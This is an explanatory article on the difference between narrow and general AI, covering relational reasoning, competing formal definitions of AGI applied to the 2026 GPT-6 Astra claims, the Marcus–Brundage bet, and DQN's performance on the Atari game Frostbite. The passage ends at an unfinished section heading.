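# Narrow AI, General AI and Learning About Objects and Relations Without Labels

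## What narrow AI, general AI and unsupervised relational reasoning mean

A narrow artificial intelligence (AI) system does one task or one family of tasks, and its makers have to rebuild or retrain it before it can do anything else. A general system (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) can learn and perform most of the cognitive tasks that people can. From about 2016, many researchers held that most of the difference came from an ability infants have early, which is to work out without any teaching what objects there are, how those objects affect one another, and what the people around them want. Researchers have since built systems to test that idea, and some of the abilities they once listed as missing from AI now exist in part or in full.

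The usual example of a narrow system is Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It could not have played draughts on the same board, because its program had no way to represent a draughts piece. *The limits of machine intelligence* (Shevlin, Vold and colleagues, 2019) pairs it with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Ke Jie in 2017. Deep Blue ran on handcrafted rules, whereas AlphaGo learned by playing millions of games against itself. But nothing AlphaGo learned was of any use outside Go, so the ability to learn does not by itself make a system general.

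Shevlin and colleagues define general intelligence as the ability to use one core set of mental resources on many different tasks. By that standard, a person is more intelligent than AlphaGo. Bees and crows have some general intelligence too, so it comes in degrees. In 2019 they judged that the best artificial systems fell far short of many animals. That was before language models could answer a legal question and then debug a program, and it does not describe the systems of 2026. Their remark that we learned from the success of Deep Blue and AlphaGo that chess and Go do not require general intelligence still holds up. Whenever a machine passes a test, researchers have to decide whether the machine is more general than they thought or the test is less demanding.

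### History of the terms

People have hoped to build a general machine almost since the field began. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw wrote the first version of their General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957, and *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) describes how a later version worked. GPS had to turn one object into another. It compared the two, picked a difference, and looked in a table for an operator that reduces that kind of difference. If the operator could not yet be applied to the object, changing the object to fit became a subgoal, and GPS ran the same procedure on it. One sample problem was to turn "R and (if not P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". The two halves are in the wrong order and the "if" must become an "or", and logic has a rule for each change.

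By design, nothing in that procedure is specific to logic. But GPS could solve nothing until somebody had written a "task environment" for it, which consisted of the objects, the operators, the routines for detecting differences and the table linking differences to operators. The version Newell documented had two finished environments, one for symbolic logic and one for the missionaries and cannibals river-crossing puzzle. The general core took up about 4,700 words of computer memory and the logic environment another 2,100. People had already decided what the objects were and which differences between them mattered, two of the things an infant has to work out alone.

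John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, credited the General Problem Solver (GPS) with being the first system to separate the machinery of goals and subgoals from any particular subject. McCarthy (1986) wrote in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* that GPS failed as a general problem solver because most problems do not consist of transforming one expression into another, and most of the knowledge people use to solve them does not come as rules for such transformations.

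In the 1970s and 1980s many researchers turned to expert systems, programs that hold a specialist's knowledge of one subject, often as a large collection of if-then rules. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert System Need Common Sense*, examined one of the best known, MYCIN, which advised doctors on meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. In this area it scored better than medical students and practising physicians and about as well as specialists. But MYCIN could represent only bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments. It had no way to represent illness or death. If a user entered cholera bacteria in the patient's intestines, the program recommended only two weeks of tetracycline. McCarthy observed that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before then. He called such systems "brittle",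 meaning that they were hard to extend past what their designers had in mind and usually could not recognise their own limits.

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" came later, from people who wanted to return to the older aim. Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 in a paper about future military technology, but few AI researchers noticed. The phrase caught on through a book that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was preparing in the early 2000s. According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the book's provisional title was "Real AI". He knew this was too controversial, so he emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it, but he preferred it to the alternatives. He learned of Gubrud's earlier use only some years later.

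### Strong and weak AI

The terms "narrow AI" and "general AI" are often confused with "weak AI" and "strong AI", which the philosopher John Searle introduced in 1980. He used "strong AI" for the view that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind, and "weak AI" for the view that computers are useful tools for studying minds. Searle argued against the strong view with a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for answering Chinese questions with Chinese symbols. His answers satisfy the people outside, but he doesn't understand the questions or the answers. Searle held that a computer running a program understands no more than the man does.

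Whether Searle was right has no bearing on whether a system is narrow or general. His conclusion would be the same if the man in the room could answer questions on every subject, and someone who thought a chess computer had experiences would still have to call it narrow. Many writers nevertheless use "strong AI" to mean AGI and "weak AI" to mean narrow AI, so it helps to check which meaning an author intends. Here "narrow" and "general" describe only what a system can learn and do.

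### Learning with and without labels

Most modern AI systems are neural networks, programs with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters to improve the program's outputs, and types of training differ in where the standard for judging those outputs comes from.

In supervised learning, people provide the correct answers. For example, they label a hundred thousand photographs "cat" or "dog". The network guesses the label for each photograph, and the training procedure changes the parameters slightly to bring the guess closer to the label. In unsupervised learning, the network gets the photographs without labels, and the aim is to capture some structure in them, for instance by sorting them into groups or generating similar pictures.

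Self-supervised learning is a form of unsupervised learning that borrows the machinery of supervised learning. The procedure hides part of the data and has the network predict it from the rest: the next word of a sentence, say, or the next frame of a video. There is a right answer to compare with, but nobody had to supply it, since it was in the data all along. Language models get most of their training this way. (In reinforcement learning, which AlphaGo used, the standard is a score such as winning or losing.)

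Data without labels can still contain human help. A video of a cup falling off a table includes no description of what happens, but a person who writes "the cup fell because the cat pushed it" has already identified the objects, the event and the cause. A network that learns to predict such sentences is unsupervised in the technical sense, but people have already picked out the relations in its training data, which is help that an infant watching the cup doesn't get.

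### Features and relations

A feature belongs to one object, while a relation holds between two or more and can't be found by examining each one separately. *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning* (Santoro, Raposo and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a child who proposes a race between the two trees in the park that are furthest apart. A tree's height is a feature, and the child can judge it by looking at that tree. Being furthest apart is a relation, so the child has to judge the distance between every pair of trees and then compare those distances. Among *n* trees there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten trees give 45 distances and twenty give 190.

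The same contrast appears in a test that Santoro and colleagues used, in which a system answers questions about a picture of a few simple solids. To answer "What is the size of the brown sphere?", the system must find one object and report one feature. To answer the harder question of whether any rubber thing is the same size as the yellow metal cylinder, it must find the cylinder, note its size, and check the other objects against it. A feature is a function of one object, *f*(*a*), and a relation is a function of several, such as *g*(*a*, *b*). For questions about a short text, Santoro and colleagues treated each sentence as an object.

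They also call relational reasoning "central to generally intelligent behavior", but their experiments were designed to test only whether a small network module built to compare objects in pairs makes relational questions easier to learn.

### The argument in steps

"Unsupervised relational reasoning" is not one established technical term. It joins two claims: that intelligence works on objects and the relations between them, and that people acquire these largely without labels. Brenden Lake and colleagues, who in 2016 listed the ingredients they thought machines lacked, are the best-known source for this way of thinking. Put together, the claims yield an argument about what a general system needs:

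1. New situations are mostly new combinations of familiar things.
2. A system that represents things and relations separately can handle new combinations.
3. Nobody can label all the relations in advance.
4. So a general system must find them itself.

The first step is a plausible empirical claim. Someone who has never seen a teapot balanced on a skateboard still knows about teapots, skateboards and balancing, and can guess what happens if the skateboard moves. It is unclear how widely the claim holds, because learning to read an X-ray seems to involve new features as well as new combinations of old ones.

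Much of the second step's appeal comes from arithmetic. Ten kinds of object and five relations, such as "on" or "behind", give 10 × 5 × 10 = 500 possible facts of the form "a cup is on a book", and 250,000 ordered pairs of such facts. A system that stores whole scenes would have to be trained on an enormous number of them, while one that stores the parts has to learn only the fifteen objects and relations and a way to combine them. Whether a network trained on some combinations can handle others is again an empirical question. Stanić and Schmidhuber (2019), in *R-SQAIR*, trained a model on videos of four bouncing balls and tested it on videos of six to eight. The version with a module for relations between pairs of balls predicted the collisions better than the version without it. This is evidence for the second step, but only in a very simple setting.

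Even if the second step is true, it shows only that separate representation is enough. A general system needs separate representation only if systems without it fail, or at least do much worse, and much of the later dispute is about whether they do. A large network with no part designed for objects might still handle new combinations, either by forming such representations during training or in some other way.

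Older AI programs based on logic stated objects and relations explicitly, and Santoro and colleagues call symbolic methods "inherently relational". But the symbols were hard to connect with pictures and sounds, and small changes to the input upset the results. People also had to write in the relations themselves.

People cannot label everything. A photograph of twenty objects contains 190 pairs, and ten yes-or-no questions about each pair already require 1,900 judgements. McCarthy had met a similar difficulty when he tried to write common-sense knowledge as logical sentences. "Birds can fly" needs exceptions for penguins, dead birds and birds with their feet encased in concrete. He and others devised a logic in which a bird can fly unless something abnormal is the case, but in 1986 a general database of common sense still seemed elusive to him, because for any set of sentences he could think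 of a situation in which they did not apply. McCarthy was writing rules, however, and a learning system may not need every case. People might label a small share of the relations and leave the system to generalise, though how small a share would be enough would have to be found by experiment.

The conclusion follows only if there is no other source. One possible source is design, since engineers can build in an assumption that the world consists of objects, and evolution may have done something similar for infants. Stanić and Schmidhuber write that infants develop an understanding of objects and relations "in an unsupervised manner". The studies they cite do show such understanding within the first six months, but they cannot easily separate what a baby has learned by then from what it was born with. Human writing is another possible source, for the reason given above. The argument is also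 compatible with different ways for a system to find relations for itself, including special modules for objects and a very large network that learns by predicting text or video.

### Firt's list of what was missing

Others drew the line between narrow and general AI with a longer list. The philosopher Erez Firt took the systems of the late 2010s, which needed meticulous preparation for one kind of problem, and asked what they lacked. Firt (2020), in *The missing G*, named four abilities:

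- Unsupervised learning: the system learns a new subject with nobody telling it which features to extract, and reuses what it has learned in other subjects.
- Understanding: it has an internal representation of a thing, and can alter that representation to work out what would happen to the thing itself.
- Abductive reasoning: given partial information, it infers the best available explanation and acts on it.
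- Creativity: it produces ideas that are new, surprising and valuable, at least in a limited sense.

Firt thought these abilities were necessary for a first AGI, though perhaps not sufficient. He includes relational reasoning under understanding rather than listing it separately. He draws on philosophers who hold that understanding a subject means grasping how its parts depend on one another, so that one can imagine changing one part and work out how the rest would change.

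The list is based on conceptual analysis, not experiments, and sets no threshold for having an ability. Read literally, part of the first entry no longer distinguishes general AI from narrow AI, because language models learn from unlabelled text. Firt also expected unsupervised learning to need very few examples or none. That is a separate requirement, because a system can learn without labels and still need more text than a person could read in a lifetime.

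## Four definitions of a general system, applied to GPT-6 Astra

Firt lists the abilities a general system needs but not how much of each. Four better-known proposals, published between 2007 and 2025, are attempts to measure generality. A chess engine is narrow under all four, but their results differ for language models. That difference began to matter outside research in September 2026, because the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia both said that AGI had arrived with one such model, GPT-6 Astra.

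### Legg and Hutter: reward in every environment

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI, wrote the most abstract definition with the AI researcher Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they started from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every *μ* in *E*

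- *π* (pi) is the agent, a rule that gives the next action for any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- *μ* (mu) is one environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
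- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score, the agent's "universal intelligence".

Suppose an environment has two buttons and only the left one gives a reward. An agent that always presses left does perfectly, but it gets nothing in a second environment where only the right button gives a reward. The programs that describe the two environments are about equally long, so the environments get about equal weight. An agent that tries both buttons and then stays with the one that gives a reward loses a little at the start but does well in both environments. The sum is therefore higher for agents that learn, although the formula has no term for learning.

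The weights fall quickly as programs get longer, from 1/1,024 for an environment with a 10-bit program to about a millionth for one with a 20-bit program. Legg and Hutter intended this, following the old principle that simpler hypotheses deserve more credence, but it means very simple environments make up most of the score.

Nobody can compute Υ, because nobody can compute *K*, the length of the shortest program for an environment. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and some of those run forever without producing anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually stop. Υ also has infinitely many terms, but a long enough partial sum would come close to the total. *K* depends on the programming language, so two people who choose different languages may rank the same agents differently.

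Researchers have tried to turn the idea into a usable test. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) mentions one by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, which generates interactive environments automatically and allows for agents that think at different speeds. If anyone could compute the formula, they could use it to rank two agents, but it has no cut-off for deciding whether either is an AGI.

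### Chollet: how cheaply a system learns

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill is the wrong measure of intelligence, because engineers can give a system almost any level of skill at a fixed task through enough practice or built-in knowledge. For example, a program that stored chess positions with a good reply to each would play better with every position its makers added, but what it stored about one position wouldn't help it with any other.

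Chollet instead defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. Leaving out some detail, his formula for one task is:

skill reached × difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

A system's score is its average over a range of tasks. "Difficulty of generalising" is how far the test situations differ from those the system practised on. If two chess players reach the same strength, one after 500 games and the other after five million, they are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent by this definition. As practice increases without limit, so does the bottom of the fraction, and the score shrinks towards zero however good the player becomes. Legg and Hutter's definition, by contrast, does not lower an agent's score for what its makers put into it beforehand.

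The exact version of Chollet's definition also uses the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can compute it either. He offered a set of puzzles, ARC, as a practical substitute. The puzzles assume only knowledge that people have at birth or acquire very early, such as the ideas that objects persist and that agents have goals. The argument for unsupervised relational reasoning requires a machine to discover these things without help, but Chollet allows engineers to build them in if they count them as prior knowledge.

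ARC Prize, which now runs the tests, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The comparison with humans adds the cut-off that a definition of AGI needs.

### Morris and colleagues: breadth and performance

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Legg among them, separated two questions in *Levels of AGI* (2023): how many kinds of task can a system do, and how well does it do them? For breadth they used two categories, narrow and general, where general means a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. For performance they used five levels above "no AI":

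- Emerging: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult.
- Expert: at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
- Virtuoso: at least the 99th percentile.
- Superhuman: better than everyone.

The comparison is with people who have the relevant skill. To count as competent at translation, a system has to match an average translator, which is much harder than outperforming a random person who speaks only one language.

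Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, treats both scales as continuous. He classifies Deep Blue as narrow and strong, and OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 as perhaps general and weak. He concedes that this makes any line between "not AGI" and "AGI" arbitrary, but gives a practical reason for drawing it at the human level. A system at that level can do nearly everything a person can, so it could work as an independent agent, and its economic effects might be very different from those of a tool.

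### Hendrycks and colleagues: ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists built up over a century by working out which test scores tend to go together.

The score covers ten abilities, each worth 10%: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Knowing what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete comes under common sense, which is worth 2%. Working out what other people believe is one of five components of on-the-spot reasoning. Much of what other researchers saw as the core of general intelligence therefore makes up only a small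 part of this score.

GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. The largest gain was in on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-4 scored 0 out of 10 points and GPT-5 scored 7. GPT-5 also had full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing. Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, which means keeping new information from recent experience. Hendrycks and colleagues list only these two models on the definition's website, so GPT-6 Astra has no official score.

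The total is an ordinary average, so a system with nine perfect scores and no lasting memory would still reach 90%, even though a person with no lasting memory would have to relearn their job every day. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a different way of combining the ten scores. The choice of average makes a large difference. GPT-5 gets zero under the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together. Human tests may also be unsuitable for machines. People who do well on a short vocabulary test usually have other verbal abilities too, but nobody has shown that the same correlations hold in machines.

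### A chess engine and a language model

Comparing Stockfish and GPT-5 makes the differences between the definitions easier to see. Stockfish is a chess program that is much stronger than any human player. GPT-5 has a published score under one of the definitions.

| Definition | Stockfish | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Close to an agent with fixed habits | Probably much higher, but nobody can compute it |
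| Chollet | Very low | Depends on how unfamiliar the tasks are |
| Morris and colleagues | Narrow, superhuman | General, emerging |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | About 0% | 57% |

Stockfish's skill at chess adds almost nothing to its score on Legg and Hutter's measure. If the shortest program for chess against an opponent took 1,000 bits, that environment would have a weight of about 10^−301. In the two-button environment, Stockfish cannot detect which button gives a reward, and a program of a few lines would beat it. It would score low on Chollet's measure because its makers supplied its knowledge of chess and it cannot learn any other skill. It would score about zero on the ten human abilities because it could not read the questions.

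The definitions give different verdicts on GPT-5. Under the DeepMind scheme, it is already general, but at a low level. Todd reports that a 2025 update of *Levels of AGI* still rated the best systems "emerging". Hendrycks and colleagues put GPT-5 a little over halfway to AGI, with one ability missing entirely. Under Chollet's definition, the answer depends on GPT-5's training text. He counts prior knowledge against a model only if it is relevant to the task, so a model that passes a law exam after reading thousands of similar exams gets little credit, while one that masters a game unlike anything in its training gets a great deal. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the training text was relevant.

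Experts who have never used these formulas divide along similar lines. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser, "We got AGI when we started to have language." He reasons that a model has to learn a lot about the world to predict the next word, and can then do an open-ended range of things. By this standard, breadth is enough, at almost any level of performance. Joscha Bach, an early adopter of the term AGI, in effect replied with Chollet's point that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the whole internet. Because their criteria differ, they could disagree about whether GPT-5 is an AGI even if they agreed on every fact about it.

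### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a press briefing its president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, by Siegler, reports that he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the briefing. He was firmer in an interview that the AGI Society quotes: "For me personally, I do think we're there." On 6 September Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted that "AGI has arrived", but like Brockman he gave no definition of AGI or test for it.

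Huang had a commercial interest in the answer. The Next Web (2026) noted that he said in the same post that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, and that he was replying to the head of the company that built the data centre. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI,’* reported him saying in March that AGI had already been achieved, which, if true, means that it did not arrive with Astra.

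Under OpenAI's charter, an AI system counts as AGI if it works autonomously and does better than people at most of the work that has economic value. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told the Australian technology magazine Information Age that what counts as valuable work depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. Her criticism is fair, but the charter's definition is still more demanding than anything Brockman offered. Todd interprets the definition as requiring that employers would rather hire the AI than a person for almost any job. Writing before Astra, he judged that AI had clearly not reached that point. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" but had also said that it was "sort of" here, or close.

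The AGI Society, which is linked to the field's research conference and journal, responded on 10 September by comparing Astra's results with the tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. The Society noted that there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI. OpenAI's own figures for Astra were uneven. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests operating a computer, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests working through a command line. The makers of each test decide how hard it is, so these scores are not percentages of human ability.

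There were no results for Astra on some of the oldest tests. The Society could enter only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to produce something its designers cannot explain. Other proposals on its list involve a body. In the coffee test suggested by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot enters an unfamiliar house and makes coffee. The definitions from Morris and colleagues and from Hendrycks and colleagues both leave out physical skill, so a system could satisfy either and fail Wozniak's test.

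The Society also warned against crediting one system with the work of another. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra found the proof, and Astra translated it into a form that a computer could check. The proof is therefore stronger evidence of what OpenAI can build than of what Astra can do.

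Applying the four definitions to Astra gives no single answer. Legg and Hutter's definition has no cut-off. For Chollet's definition, the best evidence is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, where Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. But the ARC Prize definition covers every skill a person can acquire, and the organisation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. On the DeepMind scale Astra is plainly general, but it is unclear whether it is "competent", which means matching the median skilled adult on most kinds of task. Todd's list of things that AI did worse than almost anyone in early 2026 included managing a project over several days and dealing with people who are trying to cheat it. Rating Astra "competent" would require results on tasks like those.

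### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

The most detailed standard in the argument came from a bet between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They made the bet on 30 December 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists its ten tasks in three groups.

- For ordinary adults: follow a new film and answer questions about its plot and characters; do the same with a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without making anything up; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve original puzzles in it.
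- For experts: write persuasive legal briefs that cite no invented cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.
- For the most gifted people: write Pulitzer-standard books; write Oscar-standard screenplays; make Nobel-standard scientific discoveries; convert arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check.

If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000. A panel of judges decides. Ten entirely separate systems would not count, but engineers may adapt a system to a task with modest resources. The two men suggest a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work.

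Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality. Fewer than eight would not necessarily be evidence against it. The first two groups contain only six tasks, so a system must also do at least two tasks that hardly any people can do. Nearly everyone, including most people with a doctorate, would fail to reach eight.

On the day of Astra's release, Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive but said its ARC result was not proof of AGI. As far as he knew, no AI had yet done any of the ten tasks. Some evidence from that day and since is relevant to the tasks but doesn't settle them. Astra's play in unfamiliar games is relevant to the video-game task, though the ARC games are small, turn-based puzzles and the bet specifies "almost any" new game. Its work on the Navier–Stokes proof is relevant to converting proofs, but the clarified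 terms require success on 20 papers out of 20 from different areas of mathematics. The judges would have to decide whether the Navier–Stokes solution itself counts as a Nobel-standard scientific discovery.

### Do the goalposts keep moving?

*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, by the consultancy Forrester, accused the critics of moving the goalposts from AGI towards superintelligence. It pointed out that Marcus had helped to write the ten-ability definition, and then discussed the tasks in his bet.

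The dates support only part of this. Marcus published the ten tasks about ten months before the ten-ability definition and 20 months before Astra, so he did not invent them to exclude Astra. But they were a harder test than one he had set earlier. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, offered Musk a bet on whether an AI could do three of five tasks. Four were the film, novel, code and proof tasks that are also on the 2024 list, and the fifth was cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. The 2024 list dropped the cooking, added books, screenplays and discoveries at the level of the world's best, and required eight tasks out of ten. Marcus and Brundage did say openly that some of their criteria were for matching leading humans.

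Definitions of general AI can also become less demanding. Forrester published its own criteria in August 2025 and later judged that Astra met them. But the first stage in those criteria, "competent AGI", only requires a system to work within a specific domain and under close supervision. Such a system could be narrow in the ordinary sense of the word.

The usual defence of raising the bar is that the earlier tests were poor proxies, as when people wrongly thought that only a general intelligence could play chess well. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus used a version of this defence against an earlier claim of AGI in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, arguing that high benchmark scores are not the same as flexibility in the real world. The defence works for chess because anyone could check that Deep Blue lacked the general ability that the game was supposed to reveal.

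Critics had fewer failures to point to with Astra. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Marcus suspected that there would be "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks. Both predictions were reasonable given the record of earlier models, but neither man named an actual failure. A month later, Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that outside researchers were warning that Astra's scores owed much to heavy optimisation of its prompts. This objection is more specific, and further testing can check it. Without such evidence, a critic could dismiss any result by calling the test a poor proxy as soon as a machine passed it.

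ARC Prize avoided the problem by saying when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues also fixed their standard in advance, and part of it scores how well a system stores long-term memories. Forrester holds that AGI is here but says that what Astra learns during a session "dies with the run". If Astra would therefore score zero on that part, as GPT-5 did, its total cannot exceed 90%. Engineers can let a model save notes and read them back later, and Todd expected such additions to help most with memory. People using the definition would have to agree, before scoring such a model, whether using saved notes counts as learning or only as looking something up.

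## Learning one video game at a time: the Frostbite example

In 2015 DeepMind published the Deep Q-Network (DQN), a program that learned to play dozens of old Atari console games from the screen and the score alone. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) presented it as a general-purpose learning agent. A year later, four cognitive scientists used Frostbite, a game that DQN played badly, to explain what they thought such programs lacked.

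### How the DQN learns

The DQN is a neural network that learns by reinforcement, repeating four steps:

1. The network receives the pixels of the last few screens. One screen would not be enough, because it doesn't show which way a ball is moving.
2. For each joystick action, the network outputs a number. This is its estimate of all the points still to come if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. Researchers write the number as *Q*(*s*, *a*), where *s* is the situation and *a* the action.
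3. The program usually takes the action with the highest number. Now and then it takes a random one, which lets it discover moves it would otherwise never try.
4. The game returns a new screen and perhaps some points, and the program uses them to correct its estimate.

The correction moves *Q*(*s*, *a*) towards this target:

points just scored + *γ* × (highest *Q* on the new screen)

Here *γ* (gamma) is a number slightly below 1, such as 0.99, so later points count a little less than immediate ones. Suppose the network's estimate for "left" is 10. The program moves left and scores 1 point, and the network's highest estimate for the new screen is 12. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 12 = 12.88, so training changes the parameters to move the estimate for "left" a little closer to 12.88. The target is partly an estimate too, but it includes the points actually scored, and their effect spreads backwards,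 so estimates rise first for the screen just before a point, then for the screen before that.

The program also stores its experiences and trains on random samples of them, a method called experience replay. When Kumaran, Hassabis and their colleagues switched replay off, the program's performance fell severely.

The results were impressive for 2015. The DQN reached human level on 29 of 49 games, defined as at least 75% of a professional tester's score on a scale where random play is zero. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, it learned to tunnel through one side of the wall so that the ball would bounce around behind it.

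DeepMind used the same network design and settings for all 49 games but trained a new network from scratch for each. A network trained for one game could not play another well, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes. The learning procedure was therefore fairly general, but each network it produced was narrow.

### The Frostbite challenge

In Frostbite, the player has to build an igloo and reach it before time runs out. Each jump onto a white ice floe adds a piece to the igloo and turns the floe blue, and blue floes add nothing. The floes drift left and right, and the player has to avoid birds and bears. A good player therefore has to plan several jumps ahead.

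In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) compared the DQN with the professional tester, who had practised each game for about two hours. The DQN trained on 200 million frames of Frostbite, which is about 924 hours of play, or almost 500 times as much as the tester had. It also replayed each frame about eight more times on average. It still scored less than 10% of the human level.

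Improved versions soon did much better. One reached 83% of the tester's score and another reached 96%, or 172% when the test games started in a less demanding way. But they still learned slowly. The first was below 3.5% after two hours and at 46% after 231 hours. Random play would score about 1.5%.

Two of the four researchers, Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, also tried the game themselves. Each watched an expert on YouTube for about two minutes before playing. The tester averaged 4,335 points. Ullman scored 3,520 after about five minutes of practice and 7,810 after 15, while Tenenbaum scored 4,060 after about five minutes and 6,710 after no more than 20. The test was informal. Both players knew what they hoped to show, and the test compared their single games with the tester's average over 30. Still, the gap between 20 minutes and hundreds of hours is too large for these limitations to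 explain.

### New goals for the same game

Speed was only half of the criticism. Lake and colleagues also imagined asking someone who knew Frostbite to play it with a different aim:

- get the lowest possible score;
- get as close as possible to 300 points without going over;
- beat a friend, but only just;
- touch every ice floe once and only once;
- teach a friend to play.

A person can attempt any of these right away. The DQN can't, because it has learned only a policy, or rule for choosing actions, for one goal. Suppose a player has 290 points, wants exactly 300, and has to decide whether to jump. The player needs to know how many points that jump will add, but the DQN's number for the jump combines all the points from the rest of the game.

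The program can't reliably get the lowest score by picking the action with the lowest number, because every number is based on the best possible play from the next move on. The lowest number therefore marks the worst first move in an otherwise good game, which isn't necessarily how the worst game starts.

A model of the game that predicts what happens after each action would work for all these goals. For example, it would predict that if the player jumps now, he lands on the white floe, the floe turns blue and the igloo gets another piece. Someone with such a model can search it for actions that lead to 300 points, or to an early death, without playing thousands more games. Researchers call methods that use such predictions "model-based" and methods like the DQN's "model-free".

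Nobody had run the DQN on the listed goals, so the argument was based on how the program works. Engineers could train a network on many goals by giving it the current goal along with the screen, but they would have to choose the goals and have the network practice them. People need little or no retraining for a goal they have just heard of.

### The missing ingredients

Lake and colleagues explained the difference by listing things that people bring to a new task and the DQN did not:

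- Intuitive physics: everyday expectations about objects, for example that they are solid and go on existing. When a bear first appears in a later level, a player with these expectations can treat it as one more moving object.
- Intuitive psychology: everyday expectations about agents. A person who sees an expert steer around the birds infers that the expert thinks they are dangerous, and doesn't have to lose a life to find out.
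- Causal models: knowing what produces what. Jumping on a white floe makes the igloo grow, whereas the time on the clock merely changes while it grows.
- Compositionality: building representations out of reusable parts. A level with three birds and two bears is then a new arrangement of familiar things.
- Learning to learn: using earlier tasks to learn later ones faster.

They called the first two "start-up software" because infants show signs of both, but they left open whether babies are born with these abilities or learn them. For their purposes, it was enough that children have them long before playing a video game.

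Their best evidence for the value of the last three came from a program they had built to recognise handwriting, which represents a letter as a series of pen strokes and the relations between them. After training on about 150 characters from five alphabets, it could recognise a new character from a single example about as well as people, who were wrong about 5% of the time. The best neural networks trained on the same alphabets were wrong 25% of the time. As the researchers acknowledged, though, they had built some of the helpful structure in by hand, so the result shows that the structure is useful more clearly than it shows how a machine could acquire it.

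An adult playing Frostbite has spent decades among moving objects, while the DQN started with nothing. A critic could call the comparison unfair for that reason. Lake and colleagues accepted the difference and thought it supported their view that a machine that learns like a person has to start a new task with knowledge it can use. We still need to test whether trained agents are as inflexible as they claimed, and how much of people's learning speed comes from prior knowledge.

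### Small changes to familiar games

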